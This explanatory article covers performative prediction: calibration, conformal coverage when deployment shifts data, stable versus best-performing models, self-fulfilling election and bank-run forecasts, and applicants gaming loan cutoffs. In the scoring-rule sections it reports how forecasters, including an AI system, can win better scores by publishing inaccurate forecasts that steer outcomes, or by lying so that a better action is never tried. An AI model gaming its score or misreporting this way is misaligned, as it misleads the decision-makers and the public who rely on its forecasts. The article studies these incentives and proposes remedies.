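# Uncertainty estimates that fail because the system was deployed

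## What an uncertainty estimate promises and how deployment breaks it

Many computer systems attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions about people. A bank's model gives each loan applicant a probability of default, and a navigation service gives a range of likely arrival times. Developers test these estimates on records of past cases. An estimate that passes can still be wrong after release, because people respond to the system's output. If a model rates borrowers as risky and they are charged more interest as a result, they find the loan harder to repay. Drivers turn off a road that the navigation service has just marked as slow.

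Researchers call this setting, in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts, performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, and researchers in the field have mostly looked for models that stay accurate on the data their deployment produces. Separately, the uncertainty a model reports can be wrong in a way that no test on past data will reveal.

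### Calibration and coverage

An uncertainty estimate is usually a probability or an interval. Probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. The test for intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the interval or set. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

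Calibration and coverage are both averages over many cases, which makes them weaker than they may sound. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over everyone, from conditional coverage, which must hold for people with any given set of features. Similarly, a method with 90% marginal coverage may cover 95% of one group and only 50% of another, if the well-covered group is eight times as large. Marginal coverage therefore doesn't tell a patient how reliable her own test result is.

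### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili can do no better than even odds on either question, but a dictionary would settle the second.

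An invented example shows both kinds of uncertainty. A tourist board wants to forecast attendance at street markets, in thousands of visitors. When no forecast is out, attendance follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The board estimates the mean by averaging its records of 10,000 such markets. The standard error of that estimate, 1 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, is the epistemic uncertainty. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, the board's 90% interval is 4 plus or minus 1.645, or 2.355 to 5.645. Including the epistemic uncertainty would widen it by less than one part in ten thousand.

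Real models learn far more than one number, so developers need general methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. One common method is Bayesian inference, in which the learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that the more the posterior concentrates in a small region, the less uncertain the learner is. The other common method is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks independently and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

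### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that uses past errors on held-out data to set intervals with a guaranteed coverage. It requires no assumption that outcomes are normal, or that the model is any good. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the split version as a short algorithm. A developer who wants 90% coverage takes these steps:

1. Set aside n past cases for calibration, and train the model on other data.
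2. Compute the model's error on each calibration case, for example the absolute difference between prediction and outcome.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, state the interval that runs from the prediction minus that error to the prediction plus that error.

With 999 calibration cases, the position is 0.9 × 1,000, so the 900th smallest error sets the width. If the tourist board set aside another 999 market records, the 900th smallest error would be close to 1.645 and the interval would barely change.

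*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) includes a version of the guarantee's short proof. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 999 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when that error is among the 900 smallest, so the chance of this is 900 in 1,000. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wide.

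The argument rests on exchangeability, the condition that new cases and calibration cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. In the words of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), the test point must have "no special status" among the calibration data. Deployment can give it special status because someone has seen the model's prediction for the new case, while the calibration cases come from a time before anyone had seen the model's predictions.

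When exchangeability fails, the possible loss of coverage is limited by how far the data distribution has shifted. The usual measure of this shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration cases and the new cases. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a finer bound, which depends on the change in the model's errors rather than in the raw data. Under this bound, a shift that brings in different people but leaves the distribution of errors unchanged does not reduce coverage.

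### What changes on release

Now the tourist board publishes its forecast. People like a lively market, so each extra thousand visitors in the forecast attracts another 500. Mean attendance becomes 4 + 0.5 × the published forecast. All the past records are from before the board published forecasts, which is equivalent to a published forecast of 0.

The board publishes 4, and mean attendance rises to 6. The stated interval still runs from 2.355 to 5.645. A normal outcome with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 falls inside it about 36% of the time, and in nearly all the misses attendance is above the interval. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.68, so the bound of Mahrous and Di Pietro guarantees only that coverage stays above 22%. Split conformal prediction does no better than the normal formula here, because it also takes its errors from the old records.

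The predictions also become less accurate. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study outcomes that respond to a prediction in this linear way. They bound the extra loss when a model is trained under one set of predictions and tested under another. For squared error, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the extra loss is the average of (response strength × change in prediction)². For the board, this is (0.5 × 4)² = 4, which raises its expected squared error from 1 to 5.

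Perdomo and colleagues describe every kind of response with a distribution map, the usually unknown rule that links each model to the data distribution that results from deploying it. In the market example, the map gives, for each forecast p, a normal distribution with mean 4 + 0.5p and standard deviation 1. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, use the general form of this family, with mean μ + εθ and variance σ², to compare retraining methods.

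Sensitivity, written L, is how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the deployed model. Its value depends on how distance is measured, so it means little unless the distance is specified. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the forecast by 1 shifts the whole attendance distribution by 0.5, so L is 0.5 under this distance. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation instead because it limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that the outcome falls inside the interval. Under total variation, L is about 0.2 for the same market.

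### Retraining and the stable model

The natural response to a failing model is to collect new data and refit it. Suppose the board gathers 10,000 new records while the forecast is 4. The records average 6, so the board publishes 6, and attendance changes again.

| Deployment | Published forecast | Stated 90% interval | Mean attendance after release | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.355 to 5.645 | 6 | 36% |
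| 2 | 6 | 4.355 to 7.645 | 7 | 74% |
| 3 | 7 | 5.355 to 8.645 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.855 to 9.145 | 7.75 | 89% |

The gap between forecast and mean attendance halves with each deployment, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, as the forecast approaches 8. When the forecast is 8, mean attendance is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and coverage is the full 90%. The board reports the same standard error of 0.01 and the same interval width at every deployment, including the one where nearly two thirds of outcomes fall outside the interval.

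A forecast of 8 is a stable model, meaning that it best fits the data its own deployment produces. Retraining reaches it here because attendance changes by less than the forecast does. If attendance changed by more, each retraining would move the forecast further from the stable value.

Stability is easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that one need only collect data under the current model, fit a new one, and see whether it does better. They liken stable points to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data a stable model generates. Another model might still have a lower error on the data its own deployment would generate. The model with the lowest such error is the best-performing one, and it is harder to find because data gathered under one model do not generally show how another would perform once deployed.

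If the tourist board judges forecasts by squared error, its stable model is also its best-performing one. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give a case where the stable model is the worst one available. People belong to one of two equally large groups, coded as X = −1 and X = +1. The model predicts an event with probability 0.5 + θX, and the event then happens with probability 0.5 + LθX, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. The expected squared error is 0.25 + (1 − 2L)θ². As long as L is below 1, retraining leads to θ = 0, a prediction of 50% for everyone. But if L is also above 0.5, then 1 − 2L is negative and any other θ gives a lower error.

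The stable model is also the calibrated one. With L = 0.75 and θ = 0.5, the other model predicts 100% for one group and 0% for the other, but the event happens to 87.5% of the first group and 12.5% of the second. Its squared error is 0.125, half that of the stable model, but both of its probabilities are wrong. The stable model's 50% is correct for both groups. A model can reach a low error by fitting people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A developer who tracks only the error cannot tell the two apart, and steering can lower the error while making calibration worse.

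### Other causes and slower responses

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes these outside changes from deployment-induced shift, which is caused by the system's own deployment. For example, an ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, but if a triage system leads patients to arrive at different times, that shift is deployment-induced.

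What retraining can achieve depends on whether the forecast itself caused the change in attendance. Suppose visitors ignored the forecast, but a new railway line opened in the month of its release and brought 2,000 extra people to each market. The board would see the same results as before, an average of 6 and coverage of 36%. Publishing 6 would fix the problem at once, because attendance would stay at 6. If the forecast had caused the change, publishing 6 would move attendance to 7.

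Responses also differ in direction. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-fulfilling loops, where the model's effects confirm its predictions, from self-negating ones, where people's actions prevent the predicted outcome. If visitors disliked crowds, and each thousand in the forecast kept 500 people away, a forecast of 4 thousand would bring mean attendance down to 2 thousand. With retraining, the first four forecasts would be 4, 2, 3 and 2.5 thousand, approaching about 2.67 thousand. Coverage at those deployments would be 36, 74, 86 and 89%, the same as before, because the gaps between forecast and mean attendance are the same size. The misses would fall below the interval at the first deployment and above it at the second.

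People's responses to a system can also change over time. A reaction is a response within one encounter, such as reading a forecast and deciding to go. Adaptation is changed behaviour learned over many encounters, as when regular visitors discover that the forecasts run low and start to correct for it. The basic distribution map cannot represent the difference, because its environment responds to each model as though it were the first ever deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the framework so that the response depends on the current state of the population as well as on the model. This version can describe groups that acquire information and resources at different speeds.

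Slow adaptation makes early checks misleading. Suppose that after the board publishes 4, mean attendance moves half of the remaining distance to 6 each month. It would be 5, 5.5 and 5.75 in the first three months, with coverage of about 74%, 56% and 46%. A check after one month would reveal a problem but badly understate it.

### Ignorance that more records cannot reduce

At the first deployment, the board's forecast is off by 2, which is 200 times its standard error. Enlarging the archive to a million records would have reduced the standard error to 0.001, but the forecast would still have been off by 2.

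The standard error measures uncertainty about average attendance when no forecast is published. It doesn't cover uncertainty about how visitors respond to a forecast. The records contain no information about that response, because the forecast never varied while the board collected them. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty have the same gap. A Bayesian posterior over mean attendance would be concentrated around 4, and a hundred networks trained on the records would all predict about 4, with little disagreement.

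*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the general point with a construction that involves no deployed model. Data can be collected at two places. At place 0, every label is a fair coin flip. At place 1, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from place 0, and the task is to predict a label at place 1. The uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however much training data there is. None of it is aleatoric, because someone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty. A single observation at place 1 would remove all of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove. When all the data predate a model's release, uncertainty about the response to its predictions belongs to the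 second part.

Ensembles do not measure epistemic uncertainty reliably. Young shows that when models are trained across many datasets and training fully determines the predictor, the members' disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In the experiments, disagreement dropped by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat. When networks are trained once on a single dataset until they fit it exactly, the remaining disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. This disagreement can be too small or too large, and its formula does not include the true uncertainty.

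One can object that this is partly a dispute over words. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the answer depends largely on what one counts as knowledge. If any conceivable data may count, the uncertainty in Young's construction is reducible. Young accepts this, but replies that the tools in use rely on more data of the same kind, for instance when they select uncertain cases for further sampling. That seems right, and it is what matters for a deployed system, because the quantity on the dashboard, whatever one calls it, shrinks as the archive grows.

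Bayesian methods are not themselves at fault, since the board could include the response as an unknown in its model. If its prior for the response is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, attendance under a forecast of 4 has a predictive standard deviation of about 2.24, and the 90% interval is 4 plus or minus 3.68. That interval would cover about 95% of outcomes after release, and extra pre-release records would rightly leave it almost unchanged. But its width comes from the board's judgement, and with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, coverage would have been about 41%.

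In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove a lower bound on the extra error that can result from not knowing exactly how predictions change outcomes. They consider yes-or-no predictions that shift the probability of the outcome by a linear rule with four constants. For example, a pessimistic prognosis might raise a patient's chance of getting worse from 50% to 60%. If the developer knows the constants exactly, data from before deployment are enough to learn a good classifier. If the developer knows only a range for each constant, and the widths of the ranges add up to ε, then for any learning method there are problems on which its error rate is at least ε/4 above the best achievable rate at least half the time. With a total width of 0.4, that is ten percentage points, however large the training set. This is a worst-case result,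 and the typical excess error may be smaller.

The missing knowledge has to come from data in which the prediction varies. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records gathered under a single deterministic model, which always gives the same prediction for the same features, cannot in general be used to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction. If the board had kept only the records from its first deployment, an average of 6 would fit a base of 4 with a response of 0.5 and a base of 6 with no response equally well. Randomised predictions remove the ambiguity. Under extra assumptions, some properties of ordinary models, such as a sharp cut-off between approval and refusal, also remove it.

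The board could easily run a trial. Publishing a forecast of 4 at 100 markets would give their mean attendance with a standard error of 0.1. Comparing that mean with the old records would give the response to within about 0.025, provided that nothing else had changed in the meantime and that visitors to the trial markets respond like everybody else. The second condition can fail badly. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that influence both the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. For example, regular visitors to the trial markets might come because a busy day was forecast, while the wider public stayed away to avoid the crowds. The board would then measure a response with the wrong sign.

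## Published forecasts that move the outcome they predict

An election happens only once, so a forecaster who misjudges the public's reaction can't correct the forecast afterwards, as the tourist board could at the next market. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, trace the early doubts about such forecasts to a regress that the economist Oskar Morgenstern described in 1928. The forecaster adjusts the figure to allow for people's reaction, but people then react to the adjusted figure, so the forecaster has to keep adjusting it endlessly.

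Voters react to what they read about a race. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, while parties that were losing ground got no sympathy vote. Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, cite studies that found the same bandwagon effect in the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout.

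### Why a published forecast can still come true

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, while Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made a more general argument with a market price as their example. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the reasoning they share. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows from publishing it. The forecast is correct, or self-consistent, if R(P) = P. Such a P is a fixed point of R and corresponds to the stable model of the previous section. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous and the outcome is bounded.

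A graph can show when a forecast of a vote share can be correct even though publishing it changes the result. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the result, both running from 0 to 100%. A forecast is correct wherever the curve of results meets the diagonal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

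Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds a quarter of a point to her share. Her vote share is then 0.40 + 0.25 × the forecast share. If a pollster publishes 40%, she gets 50%, and if the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 52.5%. A forecast P matches the result when P = 0.40 + 0.25P, which gives P = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53.3%. Publishing that accurate forecast also makes her win an election she would otherwise have clearly lost.

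Repeated correction would reach the same figure, since a forecast of 40% leads to 50%, then 52.5%, then 53.1%. The philosopher Roger Buck took this convergence to be the point of the theorem, which Grunberg and Modigliani called a tempting mistake in their 1965 reply. A correct forecast can exist even where repeated correction moves the forecasts further from it. If the vote share were 1.25 − 1.5 × the forecast share, a forecast of 50% would be correct. But a pollster who published 48% would see a vote share of 53%, and publishing each result as the next forecast would then produce 45.5% and 56.75%. The pollster would have to find the 50% forecast by solving the equation before publishing anything.

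Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social prediction is making a correct private forecast, and that publishing it adds little difficulty. Palacio-Vera makes the serious objection that the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If voters responded half as strongly, the candidate's share would be 0.40 + 0.125 × the forecast share, and the self-consistent forecast would be 45.7%. A pollster who wrongly assumed the stronger response would publish 53.3%, and the candidate would lose with 46.7%. Like the tourist board, the pollster cannot tell from past records how strong the response is.

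There may also be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that for a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The cosmologist John Barrow objected, in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. Votes are discrete, but this matters little in a large electorate. With a million voters, rounding a continuous curve to whole votes changes the result by at most half a vote, or 0.00005 percentage points. A more serious obstacle to applying the theorem arises when many people change their behaviour at the same figure.

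### Responses with no solution, or with several

Suppose a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote when the forecast puts her ahead. If it gives her 50% of the vote or less, they turn out and she gets 52%. If it gives her more than 50%, some stay at home and she gets 48%. The curve of result against forecast jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, so every forecast the pollster could publish is wrong.

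Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe the same problem for Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. The paper proposes making the forecast conditional on the policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. This forecast is correct whatever the policymakers decide, because it affects cases only through the policy. An election forecaster could make a forecast conditional on turnout, but this would work only if the forecast did not also change whom people voted for.

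Other responses to a published forecast allow several self-consistent forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the actual probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which equals p when p is 10%, 60% or 90%.

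Publishing a forecast of 50% makes the actual probability 47.6%, and publishing 70% makes it 71.8%. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability the last one produced, the forecast would drift to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above. A forecast of 60% is also correct, but even a tiny error would start the drift.

### Finding calibrated forecasts by trial

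A fixed-point theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but does not give a practical way to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides an efficient method for predictions that a developer makes many times. For example, a school might predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those below a cut-off.

The method assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that a prediction may change a pupil's outcome but not the features used to make it, such as earlier grades. It also assumes that new pupils come from the same population and respond by the same rule, and that the school can publish predictions and observe what follows. The response can take any form, including one with jumps, and the school need not know it in advance.

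Perdomo's goal, which researchers call multicalibration, is stronger than overall calibration. The developer chooses a collection of tests, each of which gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features and prediction. For every test, the weighted average of outcome minus prediction must be close to zero. A test that gives everybody a weight of 1 checks only the overall average. Another might give weight only to pupils from one district with predictions near 30%.

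The method works in these steps:

1. For a new pupil, consider each possible prediction and add up the past errors, outcome minus prediction, giving more weight to cases that resemble this one.
2. If the total shows that past predictions were too low even at 100%, predict 100%. If it shows that they were too high even at 0%, predict 0%. Otherwise, find the prediction at which the total is zero.
3. Publish the prediction, observe the outcome and add the new error to the record.
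4. After n pupils, stop learning. For each later pupil, pick one of the n past prediction rules at random and use it.

The algorithm behind the first three steps, K29, keeps errors small on average even against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Pupils and teachers who react to a prediction can't make the errors larger than such an opponent could. For k tests that vary continuously with the prediction, Perdomo proves that the error on every test is at most √(k/n) + 4√((log k + log(1/δ))/n), with probability 1 − δ. With ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million. An election forecaster will never have that many cases, though a school system or a hospital chain might.

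Perdomo deals with jumps by randomising the forecast. In his example, an event has probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 50%, and p − 0.01 after a higher one, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%, the event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one. The average is 50.05%, which is also the average forecast.

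This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because each forecast is still wrong by a percentage point. It covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests barely distinguish 50% from 50.1%. The weakness matters more when the event's probability jumps further between the two forecasts. If the event had a 90% chance after a forecast of 50% and a 10% chance after one of 50.1%, choosing between them by coin toss would pass the tests nearly as well, although each forecast would be wrong by about 40 points.

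Perdomo warns that calibrated predictions may be undesirable. In his example, the coin toss has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst any forecast can reach, while announcing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01. He also proves that multicalibrated predictions are stable for yes-or-no outcomes, so this is a new example of the gap between stable and best-performing models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Oesterheld and colleagues make a very similar point, that a perfectly self-consistent forecast can have an arbitrarily bad score. Data from the deployed system would not reveal the problem, because the outcomes look as if they came from the predicted probabilities, and an auditor could easily conclude that the system predicts well and has no influence on the outcomes.

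Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as forecast them. But low error is a poor guide to which outcomes it should steer toward. If announcing 0% makes an event happen 1% of the time, and announcing 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, both forecasts have the same error. If the event is graduation, a school should strongly prefer the second. Perdomo notes that developers can instead choose an objective that rewards the outcome they want.

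### Why extreme outcomes earn better scores

Organisations that pay for forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting honest beliefs. If the forecaster announces probability p and the actual probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). When the forecast does not affect the outcome, q is fixed, and the forecaster does best by setting p equal to q. A forecast that influences the outcome also lets the forecaster reduce the second term by pushing q towards 0 or 1, where the outcome is less random.

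Suppose the equation from the election example describes the candidate's chance of winning, so that q = 0.40 + 0.25p. The forecast that matches her resulting chance of winning is still 53.3%, but a forecast of 55% has a slightly lower expected error, even though she then wins 53.75% of the time. A forecaster predicting her vote share would not have this incentive to publish an inaccurate forecast, provided that the random variation in the share stayed the same size, because moving the average would not make the result easier to predict.

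Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its honest beliefs. For each such rule, the outcome can respond to forecasts in a way that allows only one self-consistent forecast, while some other forecast scores better. If smooth responses vary at random under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 1,000 random linear responses for events with five possible outcomes and obtained results for 948. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities. These are toy problems, so the average is weak evidence about real forecasters, but it shows that the errors need not be tiny.

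*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares a naive forecaster, who reports the last observed frequency, with one who minimises error after deployment. The table applies the paper's formula to an event that would happen 60% of the time if the forecast had no influence. A response strength of 0.25 means that the actual probability moves a quarter of the way from 60% towards the forecast.

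| Response strength | Self-consistent forecast | Forecast with the lowest expected error | Actual frequency after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 65% | 61.25% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

In every row, the naive forecaster would publish 60% and be right. At a strength of 0.5, the other forecaster always publishes either 0% or 100%, however likely the event was before the forecast. An event that would have happened 51% of the time gets a forecast of 100% and then happens 75.5% of the time, while one that would have happened 49% of the time gets a forecast of 0% and then happens 24.5% of the time. In a nearly even election, that two-point difference would decide which candidate the forecaster helped to win.

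Minimising error can do less harm than ignoring how people respond to the forecast. When people act against the forecast, with the same strength of 0.25, the naive forecaster publishes 60% and sees 55%. The forecaster who minimises error publishes 55% and sees 56.25%, which is closer both to the forecast and to the original 60%. Some shifts are also welcome. If patients' confidence in a drug makes it work better, an exaggerated forecast of its effectiveness may help them, though the exaggeration also makes the best drug on the market harder to find.

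All these formulas assume a yes-or-no outcome, a linear response, and a forecaster who knows that response. Tsoy and colleagues dropped the last assumption in simulations where learning algorithms had to discover the response by trial and error. After some exploration, the forecasts settled near the calculated values.

Ordinary training on past records would not lead a model to exploit its influence on outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could still happen. For example, the model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition might favour the forecasters with the highest scores.

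### Rewarding honest forecasts

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the actual probability as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly the probability responds to the forecast. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

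They suggest a simpler approach, which is to retrain repeatedly, as described in the previous section. If the retraining converges, it produces a self-consistent forecast. Each round treats the actual probabilities as fixed, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast over another, and which one the public gets depends on the starting point.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasters only on the (p − q)² part of the error, so that they gain nothing by making the outcome less random. The organiser does not know q but can estimate this part from repeated outcomes. If the event happens in a share s of n cases under the same forecast, the estimate is (s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1), which is correct on average. The estimate requires at least two outcomes, so the organiser cannot use it to score the forecast for a single election.

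Conditional forecasts alone do not remove the forecaster's incentive to lie. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better action a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the worse one and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the better action.

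Hudson uses competition to remove forecasters' incentive to steer decisions towards predictable actions. Two or more forecasters predict the result of each action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision towards a predictable action raises all their scores equally, so no forecaster gains from it. If one forecaster lies to make a better action look worse, a rival can report that action truthfully, which leads the decision-maker to choose it. Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and his experiments use only a toy environment.

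Developers can therefore often restore calibration, at least when they can observe many outcomes or know how people respond, but a forecast can be calibrated without doing any good. Suppose a bank run becomes 90% likely if a newspaper announces a 90% chance of one, and 10% likely if it announces 10%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first makes a run nine times as likely as the second.

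## Applicants who learn the scoring rule

Scores for loans, school places and jobs can fail because applicants can change the information that goes into them, whereas a forecast of a bank run can fail by changing what happens to the bank. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that favours applicants from homes with many books, since studies link the number of books to success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Their children learn no more than before, so the number of books becomes a worse guide to how well a child will do.

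A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as accepted and rejected. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their features to get a better decision.

### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which an institution publishes its classifier and each applicant may then change some of her features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains her 2. If the classifier would reject her, she makes the lowest-cost change that would get her accepted, provided it costs less than 2. Applicants whom the classifier already accepts change nothing.

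The institution wants its decisions to match what applicants were like before they changed anything. It should therefore work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and publish the one that makes the fewest errors after they have responded, rather than the one with the fewest errors on past records.

How hard it is to find the best rule depends on what it costs applicants to change their features. In the easy case, which Hardt and colleagues call separable, every set of features has a price, and an applicant pays the difference between the prices of her new and old features. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. In this case, the best rule is always a cutoff, and the institution can learn it efficiently from examples. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on large problems.

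*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two applicants, at least one could imitate the other at no cost. This is plausible when applicants differ only in how many books they own, since the one with more can throw some away, but less plausible when one has better grades and the other a better essay.

### A cutoff within reach

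Suppose a lender's score equals the applicant's true probability of repaying, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender breaks even on borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, so it sets the cutoff at 0.6. Applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.6 can raise their scores to 0.6, for example by opening new credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay.

Everyone with a true score between 0.4 and 0.6 now applies with a score of 0.6. These people repay about 50% of the time. The share of applicants who get a loan rises from 40% to 60%, and the repayment rate among borrowers falls from 80% to 70%.

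The score overstates the repayment rate by ten percentage points at 0.6 and is still exactly right above that. Averaging over all borrowers hides most of this error, because their mean score is 0.73 and 70% of them repay, a gap of only three points.

If the lender anticipates the gaming, it publishes a cutoff of 0.8 instead. People with true scores from 0.6 to 0.8 raise their scores to 0.8 and get loans, while people below 0.6 cannot reach the cutoff, so the lender accepts exactly the applicants it wanted.

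| Published cutoff | True scores of borrowers | Repayment rate of those at the cutoff | Repayment rate of all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, nobody games | 0.6 to 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 70% | 80% |

Moving the cutoff corrects the decisions but not the probabilities. Borrowers with a score of 0.8 still repay only 70% of the time, so a lender that used the score to set interest rates would charge them too little unless it also treated 0.8 as a 70% chance of repayment.

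Retraining alone would not raise the cutoff to 0.8. After the first release, the lender's records show that people at 0.6 repay 50% of the time and people at 0.61 repay 61%. The obvious response is to raise the cutoff slightly, and applicants then raise their scores to meet it. This continues until the cutoff reaches 0.7, where the people at the cutoff repay 60% of the time and the lender breaks even on them as a group. The rule is then stable, but the lender still loses money on the people in that group whose true scores are between 0.5 and 0.6.

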